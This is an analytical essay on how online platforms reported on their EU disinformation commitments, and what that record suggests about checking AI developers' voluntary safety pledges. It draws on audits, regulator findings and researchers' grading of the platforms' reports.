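# What platforms' self-reported disinformation commitments show about voluntary frontier AI pledges

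## The disinformation code and the frontier AI pledges

Online platforms and advertising bodies first signed the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation in 2018. Signatories promise to act against false and misleading content and to report on what they have done. In July 2025 the text became the Code of Conduct on Disinformation under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services. Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made similar public promises since 2023. They have said they will test their models for dangerous abilities, tell the public what they find, and guard the models against theft.

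Platforms made their first pledges about five years before AI developers did. Since then, the platforms' commitments have been rewritten, given a common reporting format, checked by outside researchers and tied to law, and they are now audited. That history is useful to anyone who has to judge what an AI developer says about itself, because checking a company's account of its own conduct is difficult in much the same way in both cases. Some of the lessons will not carry over, since false posts and dangerous AI models are very different hazards.

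### Why the EU began with a voluntary code

Most disinformation is legal because a false claim, unlike hate speech or terrorist material, is not unlawful in itself, as the European Court of Auditors noted in *Disinformation affecting the EU* (2021). In *Tackling online disinformation* (2018), the European Commission therefore started from freedom of expression, which first requires governments to refrain from interference and censorship. A law ordering platforms to delete falsehoods would have put a public office in charge of deciding what is false, and a government might abuse that power before an election. The Commission instead asked for measures that would mostly leave the speech online: less advertising money for those who spread disinformation, more prominence for trustworthy sources, clear labels on political ads, and fewer fake accounts.

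The EU's member states have the main responsibility for fighting disinformation, and in 2018 some of them had begun to act separately. France was drafting a law on false information, and the Italian regulator had proposed non-binding guidelines. The Commission thought the problem crossed too many borders for separate national responses. A voluntary code for the whole EU let it move quickly without a new law.

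The Commission still set the objectives, wanted the code by July 2018 and measurable effects by October, and warned that it might propose regulation if the results were disappointing. The companies published their text in late September. Two days earlier, the Sounding Board of the forum that the Commission had convened on disinformation found no measurable objectives or enforcement tool in the draft and concluded that it was "by no means self-regulation". The Court of Auditors later quoted the board's opinion at length.

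That is a stricter use of the word than most. Mündges and Park (2024), in *But did they really?*, borrow a looser scheme from Stasi and Parcu, who place three models of regulation along a scale:

| Model | Who makes and enforces the rules | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | Companies comply voluntarily; the state mostly watches | Power shifts to private firms; little accountability; weak protection of fundamental rights |
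| Co-regulation | Companies and the regulator negotiate the rules | The regulator may come to serve the companies it supervises |
| Statute | Lawmakers or regulators pass the rules and public authorities enforce them | Law lags behind technology; governments may use it to justify censorship |

The 2018 code was close to pure self-regulation, although the Commission had asked for it, set its aims and monitored the results. Under the DSA, it has become a form of co-regulation. The largest platforms still choose whether to sign, but those that do now face audits of the commitments they signed.

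### What the code covers and who signed it

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the disinformation code in October 2018, along with advertisers and advertising trade bodies. Microsoft followed in May 2019 and TikTok in June 2020, according to the European Commission's *2018 Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2022). The first version had 21 commitments. After several reviews criticised it as vague, a larger group rewrote it, and 34 signatories presented the strengthened code on 16 June 2022. By February 2025 it had 42 signatories. Most are fact-checkers, campaign groups, advertising bodies and firms that sell tools against disinformation, but the code matters chiefly because Google, Meta, Microsoft and TikTok have signed it. Twitter, now X, left in May 2023 under its new owner, Elon Musk.

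The code's definition of "disinformation" has broadened since 2018. *Online platforms and the advertising industry deliver EU Code of Practice* (ten Thije, 2019) summarised the original definition as verifiably false or misleading information that someone spreads for money or to deceive the public, and that may cause public harm. It excluded satire, reporting errors, misleading advertising and openly partisan news. The signatories of the current text, which the Transparency Centre publishes as the *Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, use the word to cover disinformation in the narrow sense, misinformation (falsehoods that people pass on without meaning to deceive), information influence operations, and foreign interference in the information space.

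This breadth makes the reports harder to check. A platform can count many different activities as action against disinformation, and two platforms may count different ones. Under the older definition, the Court of Auditors had already found the platforms' data hard to compare, because Facebook reported on "coordinated inauthentic behaviour" and Twitter on "manipulative behaviour".

The commitments fall into six main areas. Signatories promise to keep ads from appearing alongside disinformation or containing it, so that spreading it earns less money. They promise to label political ads, name the sponsors and maintain searchable public libraries of the ads. They also commit to act against manipulation through fake accounts, bot networks, impersonation and malicious deepfakes. They promise users tools for recognising and flagging false content, along with some teaching in how to judge what they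 read, and they promise researchers better access to platform data. Finally, platforms promise to use fact-checkers' work more consistently, extend it to every EU country and language, and pay fairly for it.

Each commitment is divided into specific steps called measures. Commitment 27, for example, is to give vetted researchers the data they need to study disinformation. Its four measures are to help set up an independent body that vets the researchers, help pay for it, share personal data through it, and run pilot projects in the meantime. The European Commission counts 44 commitments and 128 measures in the 2022 code, while the Transparency Centre counts 43 commitments in the present version. A reporting template sets out what signatories should describe or count for each measure.

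No company has to accept every commitment in the code. Each signatory fills in a subscription document that lists the commitments and measures it accepts and explains why any others are not relevant to its services. It can later drop a measure after discussing the change with a task-force that the Commission chairs, and it can leave the code by notifying the same task-force. Some of the wording also gives signatories discretion. Under one measure, they will adapt their systems for reviewing ads "as appropriate and commercially feasible", and the company selling the ads is best placed to judge what is commercially feasible.

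### What the AI developers promised

The first large set of AI pledges came out of the White House in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. The text, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), has eight commitments:

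1. Have staff and outside experts attack the models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming"), including help with biological weapons or hacking.
2. Share information about risks with other companies and with governments.
3. Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and insiders.
4. Reward outsiders who find and report flaws.
5. Give users a way to tell when AI made a sound or an image, for instance by watermarking.
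6. Publish reports on each significant new model's abilities, limits and safety tests.
7. Give priority to research on societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy.
8. Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Some of these commitments are much easier for an outsider to check than others. The sixth should produce a document that anyone can look for. In the seventh, companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and it is hard to imagine what evidence would show that a company had broken this commitment.

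The scope was narrower than the list suggests. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those more powerful overall than any then on the market. In September the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025).

The second set came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Sixteen organisations had agreed to them. Ten were companies from the United States and Canada, including OpenAI, Google and xAI, and six were from elsewhere, including Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu in China. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, kept by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia as having joined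 since.

The Seoul signatories repeated most of the White House list and added a more demanding commitment. Each company would publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it, and would explain how the company will check whether a model has reached them and what it will do then. According to the copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below the threshold. They also promised to be publicly transparent about all this, except where that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.

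Anthropic had published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), updated in December 2025, compares the twelve that existed by then. Nine contain capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a model's release, and eight give conditions for halting its development. OpenAI's framework is a fair example. A model reaches one of its thresholds if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI says it will not release such a model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. The threshold is fairly concrete, but OpenAI decides what counts as sufficient.

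The frontier AI pledges sit roughly where the 2018 disinformation code did on the regulatory scale. In both cases a government asked, companies agreed, and legislation remained a possibility. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding rules, and the companies intended to keep them until regulation covered the same ground. The disinformation code started with promises because of concerns about censorship, whereas the AI pledges did so because nobody yet knew how to do the safety work properly. The White House text describes safety testing as an open area of scientific inquiry, and the Seoul signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed. That is a reasonable argument for flexible rules, but it also lets a company rewrite the standard by which others judge it.

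### Four questions about a promise

In both fields, the company that makes the promise also holds the evidence, writes the report and has a large say in what counts as success. The White House text includes some calls for outside oversight but no detail about who would do the auditing, as an Associated Press story in PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) observed at the time. Wang and colleagues point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor the pledges, and that only the sixth commitment requires a company to publish anything about its conduct. At Seoul, the companies promised to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing whether they keep their commitments.

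It helps to keep apart four questions that are easy to run together:

1. Did the company make a report?
2. Does the report answer what the code or pledge asked?
3. Is it true?
4. Did the action work?

In 2020, platforms reported to the Commission about COVID-19. Google reported that it had blocked or removed more than 82.5 million ads related to the disease in eight months, and Twitter reported that it had found no promoted tweets containing misinformation. Google's figure is only a partial measure of action against disinformation, because some ads related to COVID-19, such as those for overpriced masks, are not disinformation. Outsiders could not check the figure without Google's records, and even an accurate count of blocked ads would not show how many others got through. Twitter's zero is even harder to interpret, because it could mean either that there were no such tweets or that Twitter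 had not looked very hard. The Court of Auditors considered such figures of limited use without a baseline for comparison and a way for the Commission to verify them.

A lack of public evidence that a company kept a pledge does not show that the company broke it, either. When Wang and colleagues scored companies on the White House pledges, they gave a zero wherever they did not find sufficient public evidence. They noted that a company might have kept the promise without disclosing it, perhaps for good reason, since describing in detail how it guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

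The third and fourth questions are probably harder to answer for AI than for platforms. When a developer publishes a system card, the document that describes a new model's tests and safeguards, anyone can compare its contents with the pledge. But only the company's internal records would show whether staff ran the biological-weapons tests as described and tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do. A researcher can expose a platform's failure using only the public service, by finding a false political ad still running. Outsiders can similarly attack the safeguards of a released AI model, but they have no comparable way to discover that the developer skipped a test or found a dangerous result in a model it has not released. The absence of a catastrophe is also weak evidence that the safeguards work, because the disasters these frameworks address would be rare even if the safeguards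 were poor.

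## How the platforms were asked to report

Under the 2018 code, each signatory wrote a yearly report on how it was keeping its commitments and largely decided what to include. The signatories also promised to answer the Commission's questions and to choose an outside organisation to review the reports. According to the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020), the only penalty for breaking a commitment was expulsion, which the other signatories had to be willing to impose.

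Many commitments were so loose that it was hard to tell what a report on them should contain. For example, the signatories promised only to make reasonable efforts towards devising ways to disclose issue-based ads, which concern a question such as health or the environment rather than a candidate. A company could probably have kept that promise by holding a few meetings about disclosure. Only Facebook settled on a working definition of issue-based ads.

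The code also left open what companies should count. The signatories argued that their businesses were too different for a fixed set of figures, and a search engine and a social network do need somewhat different ones. But the first year's figures could not be compared even roughly. Facebook reported acting against more than 600,000 ads a month in the EU in March and April 2019. Google reported 314,288 actions against EU-based advertising accounts for misrepresentation over twelve months, and Twitter reported rejecting 11,307 ads for "unacceptable business practices" over eight months. Facebook and Twitter were counting ads, while Google was counting actions against accounts. Some of the policies being enforced covered ordinary misleading advertising, which the code's definition of disinformation excluded.

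The first yearly reports came out in October 2019. The Commission wanted to know sooner whether the platforms were ready for the European elections that May, so Facebook, Google and Twitter also reported every month from January 2019. In June 2020 the Commission asked for monthly reports again, this time on Covid-19.

### What the regulators could check

The Commission asked the European Regulators Group for Audiovisual Media Services (ERGA), a group of national broadcasting regulators, to help it check the reports. ERGA (2020) planned for regulators in 13 countries to check whether the claims in Google's, Facebook's and Twitter's yearly reports were true in their own countries. The regulators worked from a common list of questions, spoke to fact-checkers, universities and consumer groups, and tried out the platforms' tools from ordinary user accounts.

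The national regulators could check little, because the reports contained very little information about individual countries and a regulator cannot check an EU-wide figure by looking at one country. In November 2019, ERGA and the Commission sent the platforms questions about each of the 13 countries, then discussed the answers with the companies in December. The answers were again generic. The signatories also never appointed the outside reviewer they had promised. The Commission wrote that they had been unable to engage a suitable one, but it agreed with ERGA that the failure to appoint one breached the code.

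To check whether the platforms had labelled all their political ads, ERGA wanted an extract of every ad, political or not, that had run in a given period. The platforms' public ad libraries contained only the ads they had labelled as political, so ERGA could not use them to find the ones the platforms had missed. ERGA asked for data through the Commission in May and October 2019, but the platforms delivered nothing further.

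Some regulators found gaps in the platforms' ad libraries by looking at the ads. Before the Polish election of October 2019, the Polish regulator found several party-sponsored spots on YouTube that were missing from Google's library. Twitter's library was out of service for the two weeks before polling day and came back immediately afterwards. In Britain, Ofcom noticed that Google identified an ad's sponsor only by the web address the ad linked to, so one party's ad could appear to come from an opponent. These checks were small, with the Polish regulator looking at about 80 ads in a five-day sample. They are good evidence that the libraries were incomplete, but they can't be used to estimate how much was missing.

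The Commission also hired a consultancy, Valdani, Vicari and Associates (VVA), to study the code. VVA interviewed signatories, platforms that had not signed, academics and campaign groups, surveyed regulators and disinformation experts, and read the yearly reports. According to the Commission's summary, VVA thought the code had done some good and should continue. It mainly criticised the code for setting no uniform standards for carrying out the commitments and for leaving its scope and some key concepts unclear. It also noted that the code had no clear, measurable indicators for comparing platforms. It recommended clearer definitions and a way of dealing with signatories that failed to comply.

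VVA went further than the other reviewers in working out what the platforms might measure instead. It proposed two kinds of indicator, which the Commission adopted in its own assessment:

- **Service level indicators** would track each company's performance. Examples were the advertising revenue flowing to the 100 most prominent disinformation websites, the number of political ads with missing or wrong labels, and the estimated share of active accounts that are fake.
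- **Structural indicators** would track disinformation itself. VVA suggested recruiting a representative sample of people in each EU country who would agree to have their online news reading monitored. Researchers could then see how much of it came from authoritative sources and how much from known purveyors of disinformation.

Several of the first kind would need data that only a platform holds. VVA assumed that an independent body would receive a dataset of all paid-for content, so that it could look for mislabelled ads. ERGA had asked for a similar extract and not received it.

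In its own 2020 assessment, the Commission drew on the companies' reports, ERGA's work, the VVA study and a report on the 2019 elections. It credited the platforms with real changes, including the first libraries of political ads in the EU. But it called the lack of data for independent evaluation and of meaningful indicators "a fundamental shortcoming of the current Code".

These three verdicts are not independent, because the Commission relied on the other two and VVA had surveyed the regulators who belong to ERGA. But the central finding depends little on anyone's judgement, since it is that ERGA asked for country figures and a full set of ads and did not get them.

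### What the Covid-19 reports added

By April 2021, six companies had produced 47 reports on Covid-19. The Irish regulator hired researchers at Dublin City University to record every action the companies mentioned in them. ERGA's *Monitoring of the COVID19 Disinformation* (2021) includes the results. The researchers counted 1,114 actions, of which 351 (32%) were new. The other 68% were repeats, some with an update and some with no new information. New actions made up 58% of Facebook's total and 12% of Google's.

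The researchers could not tell which countries the company meant for 40% of the actions. The share was more than two-thirds for Facebook and Twitter. Google and Microsoft largely avoided the problem by including a standard sentence saying that everything applied across the EU unless otherwise stated. This made their reports clearer, though readers still had to take that statement on trust.

For both Facebook and Twitter, 28% of the actions reported were unrelated to Covid-19, even after the researchers set aside cases of organised manipulation, which the companies might reasonably have thought relevant. Twitter, for example, included a campaign and emoji for International Holocaust Memorial Day on the grounds that hateful rhetoric had risen during the pandemic.

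Companies that reported badly may still have done useful work. The Slovak health ministry confirmed that Facebook had given it free advertising credits, and it saw its posts reach many more people, but ERGA learned this only by asking the ministry.

In April 2021 ERGA tried again to get country data, with a much more precise request. For February 2021 alone, it wanted to know how many Covid-19 posts each platform had removed or demoted in each monitored country, how many people had seen them first, and what share of the decisions software had made. It also asked for samples of the posts. None of the signatories sent anything useful by the deadline, and what arrived later that month was thin:

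- Facebook described public health campaigns, such as one on hand-washing, and pointed to public displays of Covid-19 posts.
- TikTok gave figures for Italy, Germany, Spain and France. It said that activity elsewhere in the EU was too low to report and that the numbers there would be unreliable.
- Twitter listed the health authorities to which it directed users, and said it lacked country figures for the posts it had acted on.

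The regulators had to look elsewhere for data. A Slovak company, Gerulata Technologies, had tracked 45 posts containing Covid-19 disinformation from Facebook pages known for it, and found that Facebook had removed none of them in February. The sample was small and deliberately chosen, so it cannot show Facebook's overall removal rate in Slovakia, which Facebook could have supplied if it had the figure.

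The European Commission (2021) followed with guidance in May. It thought the Covid-19 programme had shown that the code could produce quick action in a crisis, and that the reports had improved over the months. But it was often unclear from the reports whether a company had acted in every country and language, and without a common template, companies were hard to compare. The Commission also concluded that the reports needed independent verification. It asked the signatories to rewrite the code to include both kinds of indicator, a common template, figures for each country and a public website for the results.

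### The 2022 template

The strengthened code of 2022 mostly follows this guidance. Most of its 128 measures have one or both of two reporting requirements. A qualitative reporting element is a question that the signatory answers in words, and a service level indicator is a figure, often reported for each EU country. Regulators from ERGA drew up the template in consultation with the signatories, according to Mündges and Park.

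Signatories had six months to implement their measures and another month to submit a first report, due in January 2023. Since then, very large platforms have had to report every six months and other signatories once a year. Signatories report separately on each service, so Google, for instance, cannot give one answer for both Search and YouTube.

Some of the new indicators are much better than the 2019 figures. Under measure 2.3, companies that sell ads must report, for each country, how many ads they blocked or removed for breaking their disinformation rules. They should also report how many people the removed ads had reached. This is the sort of information ERGA had sought about Covid-19 posts, and it gives some indication of how quickly a company acts.

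Other indicators leave companies nearly as much discretion as before. Under measure 1.1, companies must report "quantitatively" on what they did to keep advertising money away from disinformation. The text in the Transparency Centre says this "could include, for instance," restricting advertising on pages or domains. One company may therefore count pages while another counts domains, so the figures they enter in the same box of the template would not be comparable.

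### Following commitment 27 through its layers

Commitment 27 covers data access for vetted researchers. An independent body is meant to let them see sensitive material, including personal data, so that individual platforms don't decide which researchers to trust.

| Measure | What the signatory promises | What it must answer in words | What figure it must give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.1 | Work with others to develop the independent body | What it did, with a detailed timeline, the outcome and any effects on its work with researchers | None |
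| 27.2 | Help pay for developing the body, from 2022 onwards | How much funding it gave | None |
| 27.3 | Share personal data with researchers through the body once it exists | How it cooperates with the body | How many of the vetted projects it has begun to work with or given data |
| 27.4 | Run pilot projects in the meantime | What the pilots are, how many research teams take part and, where possible, their topics or findings | None |

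This is far more informative than the 2018 arrangement. A company that has paid nothing towards the independent body has to disclose that, leave the answer blank or avoid the question, and a careful reader will notice any of these. An outsider could also check some of the answers, because the body would know how much money it had received and which projects it had approved.

The questions are weak because most of them concern preparations. The one service level indicator is meaningless until the body exists, and no signatory can create that body alone. A platform could answer fully and truthfully under the first two measures before any researcher had received data. The pilots in measure 27.4 should fill this gap, but the code sets no minimum size for them.

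Measure 26.2, which covers public and anonymised data, has better indicators. The suggested ones are how many researchers applied for access, how many the company accepted and rejected, and how long it took to reply. A reader could use those numbers to distinguish a platform that receives few applications from one that rejects most of them.

### The Transparency Centre and the task-force

Signatories publish their reports on the Transparency Centre, a public website they agreed to build and pay for. Before it existed, researchers might have had to search through company blog posts to find a platform's rules on disinformation. Signatories now have to list the policies they use to carry out each measure, and update the entry within 30 days of announcing or making a change. The site should also let visitors search the answers by commitment and see the figures for each country. Putting the reports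 on the site makes them easier to find, but doesn't make them more reliable, because the signatories still supply the content.

The Commission chairs the task-force that oversees the website and the other arrangements. Its members include the signatories, ERGA, the EU's diplomatic service and the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-backed network of researchers and fact-checkers. The full task-force meets at least every six months, and much of its work is done in subgroups. The members agree on the reporting template, keep a list of the manipulation techniques that platforms should report on, and discuss whether the code needs updating.

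It is useful to have the companies help design the template because they know what data they hold. Without them, regulators would probably ask for some figures that no platform could produce. But the task-force decides by consensus, so a platform can, at least on paper, hold up a change to the questions it will later have to answer.

The task-force also makes the reports harder to check. Several measures consist partly of bringing information to it. For example, platforms that test warning labels on false posts promise to discuss the findings there, and should also publish them where possible. Signatories must also describe how they took part in the task-force and which subgroups they joined. Mündges and Park point out that an outsider cannot judge the substance or sincerity of this work without seeing the minutes or interviewing participants. A company that argued for better indicators and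 one that spent a year resisting them could both truthfully report attending the subgroup on indicators.

### What a better template could and could not fix

The template was well suited to fixing the problems that vague questions had caused. When every company has to answer the same question in the same place, readers can easily spot omissions and compare answers. Mündges and Park could grade the first reports measure by measure, which would have been very difficult with the free-form reports of 2019. The new code also covers services that the old one missed. Meta has signed for WhatsApp and Messenger, whose absence from the old code ERGA had criticised.

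It is less clear how far a template could solve the shortage of country data. If Twitter had no national figures in 2021 for its action against Covid-19 misinformation, as it said, a box for each country would not have produced them. But regular requests give a company a reason to start keeping such records. TikTok's worry that numbers for small countries would be unreliable may sometimes be justified, but a reader of the report cannot easily tell a real statistical problem from an excuse.

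The figures also needed the baseline that the Court of Auditors had found missing. For fact-checking, the signatories promised to add baseline figures to put their numbers in context, but each platform proposes its own. The structural indicators were supposed to go further and measure disinformation across the whole online environment. The signatories gave themselves nine months to publish a first set and missed the deadline.

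The biggest fault the template left in place was that companies still reported on themselves. Precise questions make false answers easier to catch, but only for someone with access to the company's records. Audits of the commitments under the DSA could not begin before 2025. Until then, a platform could enter a plausible number in every box, and in most cases nobody outside the company could tell whether it was right.

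Outside organisations help answer a few of the code's questions. Platforms that report on keeping ad money away from disinformation must link to the results of any outside audits of that work. Platforms also promise to pay fact-checkers fairly, and European fact-checking organisations report, directly or through a survey, on whether they do.

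## What the platforms' reports left out

Google, Meta, Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter published their first reports on the new template in early 2023. The reports totaled 859 pages. Mündges and Park and a group of colleagues read and graded them all, the first researchers to do so for the whole code. They assessed whether each company had answered the questions it had agreed to answer. They did not set out to check whether the answers were true, but they noted that some looked doubtful.

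### How the researchers graded the reports

The researchers graded individual measures because whole commitments seemed too broad and single questions too narrow. For each measure a company had accepted, a coder recorded separately whether any requested text or any requested figures were missing, then gave the answer an overall score of 1 (poor), 2 (adequate) or 3 (good). If a company said a measure did not apply to its service and the coder believed it, the measure got no score.

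Coders used "missing" broadly. They marked text as missing if the company had skipped even one relevant part of a question. They marked figures as missing if there was no breakdown by country where the template asked for one, or if the company's method could not give reliable numbers. A measure with "missing" figures could therefore still contain many numbers. Coders scored answers more leniently overall, since an answer that partly addressed the question could get a 2 even if it lacked important details or evidence.

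Two coders graded each section separately. Mündges and Park then settled the disagreements and checked the whole set for inconsistencies. This stops one person's opinion from deciding a grade, but the line between "poor" and "adequate" is still a matter of judgment. Mündges and Park do not report how often the two coders agreed, so a gap of a tenth or two between companies probably means little.

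| Company | Average score | Measures missing some text | Measures missing some figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2.1 | 44% | 53% |
| TikTok | 2.0 | 43% | 50% |
| Meta | 2.0 | 52% | 65% |
| Microsoft | 1.9 | 54% | 59% |
| Twitter | 1.0 | 100% | 100% |
| All five | 1.9 | 55% | 64% |
| All except Twitter | 2.0 | 49% | 58% |

Twitter left many sections blank and seems to have copied much of the rest from its own website. It quit the code a few months later. The other four companies made a real effort, but they left out some of the text for about half of the measures and some of the figures for nearly six out of ten.

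Scores varied much more between services and subjects than the company averages suggest. Park and Mündges give the scores for each service in *CoP Monitor*, their longer account of the same exercise. LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, averaged 2.6 on keeping advertising money away from disinformation and 1.1 on working with fact-checkers. TikTok averaged 2.5 on tools for users and 1.2 on helping researchers. Calling either service's reporting good or bad overall would be misleading.

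The results for the six main areas of the code, with Twitter included, were:

| Area | Average score | Measures missing some text | Measures missing some figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political advertising | 2.2 | 56% | 0% |
| Ad placement | 1.9 | 58% | 64% |
| Fake accounts and other manipulation | 1.9 | 56% | 94% |
| Tools for users | 1.9 | 37% | 52% |
| Support for fact-checkers | 1.7 | 63% | 72% |
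| Support for researchers | 1.6 | 83% | 89% |

Support for researchers scored lowest, and leaving Twitter out would raise the score only to about 1.7. The companies did badly even on simple questions, and none gave all the required details of its pilot projects for sharing data under measure 27.4. The other three measures under commitment 27 got no grade because work on the independent body they depend on had not begun.

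Reporting on political advertising looks much better than it was. The perfect record on figures comes entirely from Google and Meta, because Microsoft, TikTok and Twitter said they banned political ads and most of the questions did not apply to them. Meta gave rounded numbers such as "over 8,000" and combined Facebook with Instagram. The template set a reporting period of mid-December to mid-January, but one of Meta's indicators covered October to December 2022 and another started in mid-November. The coders accepted these figures as complete, which seems generous given how strictly they defined "missing".

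Almost all the figures on manipulation were flawed. Under measure 14.2, companies report what they have done about twelve techniques, from creating fake accounts to paying influencers without disclosing it. Every service scored 1. Microsoft gave LinkedIn figures for only four of the twelve and said it could not calculate the rest, though other companies had produced figures for some of them. Under measure 14.3, companies report on helping the task-force define these same techniques, which is much easier because they can report attending meetings instead of counting fake accounts. Every service except Twitter scored 3 on that measure.

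Some scores were low because the companies had had only about six months to put the new code into practice. TikTok scored 1 on all three measures on public data because it had not yet built any tools for researchers, but within months it had opened an ad library and brought its research interface to Europe. Park and Mündges also thought the reports were much better than those under the 2018 code. Stephan Lewandowsky, a psychologist who contributed to the study, wrote in its foreword that every company except Twitter had reported in good faith.

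### Where the answers fell short

Mündges and Park give many examples of weak answers, and most of them belong to a handful of types.

Companies often described a policy when asked how they carried it out. When TikTok had to explain how it put its rules against manipulation into practice, for instance, it cited "enforcement measures applied in all Member States" and gave no details. Park and Mündges suggest that it could have said how many people moderate content or investigate covert influence operations. Companies also had to report the money and staff they had set aside for the code. Most described their safety and moderation teams in general terms, so a reader could not tell whether anyone was working on the code in particular.

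Other answers were off the subject. Under commitment 17, companies describe the tools they offer to improve users' media literacy and critical thinking. Instagram described a campaign that told young people about its own safety features, such as privacy settings and ways to manage screen time. The campaign may have been useful, but it would not help anyone recognise a false news story. Google offered researchers Google Trends as its source of live public data for YouTube. Trends shows what people search for, whereas someone studying disinformation there would want to know which videos YouTube had removed or recommended.

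Google's answer on fact-checking gave totals that did not show how much of the money went to fact-checking in the EU. Under commitment 30, platforms support fact-checkers in the EU. Google pointed to the money it gives to the International Fact-Checking Network, which works worldwide, and to the European Media and Information Fund. It did not mention that fact-checking is only one of four things the fund pays for, or say how many agreements with fact-checkers its money supported in each country. Park and Mündges see good reasons for paying through outside bodies, since a platform then has less influence over who gets the money. But Google could have paid this way and still published the breakdown.

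In some places, companies claimed success with little evidence. Meta wrote of its warning labels on fact-checked posts, "we know this program is working". Platforms also promise to design such labels according to up-to-date scientific evidence. Meta said that it consulted fact-checkers and misinformation experts closely, but did not explain what it had learned or how the labels had changed as a result. Meta may have had good internal research on its labels, but if so, its report was the obvious place to cite it.

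Companies also avoided questions by saying that the questions did not apply to them. Sometimes this was justified. Park and Mündges accept that many of the twelve manipulation techniques make little sense for a search engine such as Bing. Microsoft was less convincing when it said that commitment 15, on AI-made fakes and the algorithms that detect forbidden behaviour, did not apply to LinkedIn. Elsewhere in the report it said that LinkedIn wards off deepfakes and that it was investing in algorithms to find groups of fake accounts. YouTube said that it could not measure the effect of fact-checks because it took no action against the posts concerned. But it did show panels with fact-checks above its search results, and it could presumably have counted how many people saw them. The researchers suggest that companies should need the task-force's approval for such exemptions.

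TikTok reported that fake accounts amounted to 0.0067% of its monthly active users. Meta's estimate for its own platforms was about 5%, roughly 750 times as high. Mündges and Park called TikTok's number implausibly low but did not investigate it. The two companies may have measured different things. A platform that counts only the fake accounts it has caught will report a much smaller number than one that estimates the total, and both numbers may be accurate. But a reader who saw only TikTok's figure would conclude that it had almost no fake accounts.

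To measure fake followers on LinkedIn, Microsoft counted how many of the fake accounts it had found were following a profile or page. Even a correct count of these accounts understates the number of false follows, because one account can follow many pages. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Microsoft found 1,000 such accounts and each followed 20 pages. Those pages would have 20,000 false follows between them, but Microsoft would report 1,000. If the same accounts followed 40 pages each the next year, the number of false follows would double and the reported figure would stay the same.

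A careful reader will notice an irrelevant answer or an unsupported boast, but problems with figures are much harder to find. TikTok's figure stood out mainly because Meta had published a comparable one. The researchers could criticise LinkedIn's figure only because Microsoft had explained its method. This gives companies a reason to say as little as possible about their methods, unless the template requires them to explain every figure.

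### Comparing the reports with experts' experience

A later study, *Implementing the EU Code of Practice on Disinformation* (Botan and Meyer, 2025), evaluated the platforms' reports for January to June 2024 and surveyed people who deal with the platforms. It was written for EDMO, the EU-backed research network, and covered Facebook, Instagram, Google Search, YouTube, Bing, LinkedIn and TikTok. It focused on eight commitments on media literacy, tools for spotting disinformation, data for researchers and work with fact-checkers.

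Two reviewers assessed each service's report using a common list of questions. Some questions covered completeness, such as whether the company had described its media literacy campaigns in a particular country. Others covered evidence, such as whether the company had said how many people took part and whether the reviewer could confirm the number from another source. They rated each company's compliance with each commitment as low, partial or high.

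The summary has 32 ratings, for four companies on eight commitments. Twelve are low, 16 are partial and only four are high. Google earned two of the high ratings for its work with fact-checkers, partly because it described experiments on how fact-check panels affect users. TikTok earned the other two, for media literacy and public data, although its rating in the detailed chapter on media literacy is only partial. Microsoft got a low rating on all eight commitments.

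The reports most often lacked evidence that the companies' measures had worked. Companies listed campaigns and labels and sometimes said how many people had seen them, but rarely said whether those people then behaved differently. TikTok did report how often users cancelled a share after seeing a label on a video, but that figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many would have cancelled without the label.

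For the second part of the study, 91 experts from 25 countries took part in a survey between December 2024 and February 2025. They were mostly researchers, journalists, fact-checkers and people who teach media literacy. They listed the tools and partnerships they knew of or used, and rated them. On public data, their view of TikTok and Meta was almost the opposite of the reviewers':

| Access to public data | Meta | Microsoft | Google | TikTok |
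|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' rating of compliance | Partial | Low | Partial | High |
| Experts' overall rating | Excellent | Very poor | Good | Poor |
| Number of entries behind the experts' rating | 17 | 0 | 7 | 2 |

TikTok got its high rating because it had documented its research interface, published its application process and given figures on applications for each country. But a researcher who had used the interface complained of "poor quality data" that did not match what researchers got by collecting posts directly from the site. This researcher had finished one study with the interface but thought many other questions could not be studied with it. Meta's report scored lower because Meta did not say how many researchers used its data or where they were. The experts nevertheless found Meta's tools useful, especially its ad library.

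The survey evidence is thin. TikTok had only two entries, so one unhappy researcher could largely decide its rating. Microsoft was rated "very poor" because nobody mentioned any of its tools, which doesn't show that the tools are bad. Meta's "excellent" also looks too generous, because many of those who had used the data feed from its ad library had concerns about access and quality. People who never obtained data from a platform had nothing to rate, and they probably had the worst experience of it.

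Even so, the disagreement makes sense, because a reviewer reading a report is largely grading how well the company documented its work. A company can describe an application process in full and then supply data of little use, while another can run a good tool and say little about it. A reporting score is therefore weak evidence of how good the work is. The same caution applies to the scores that Wang and colleagues gave AI companies on the White House pledges.

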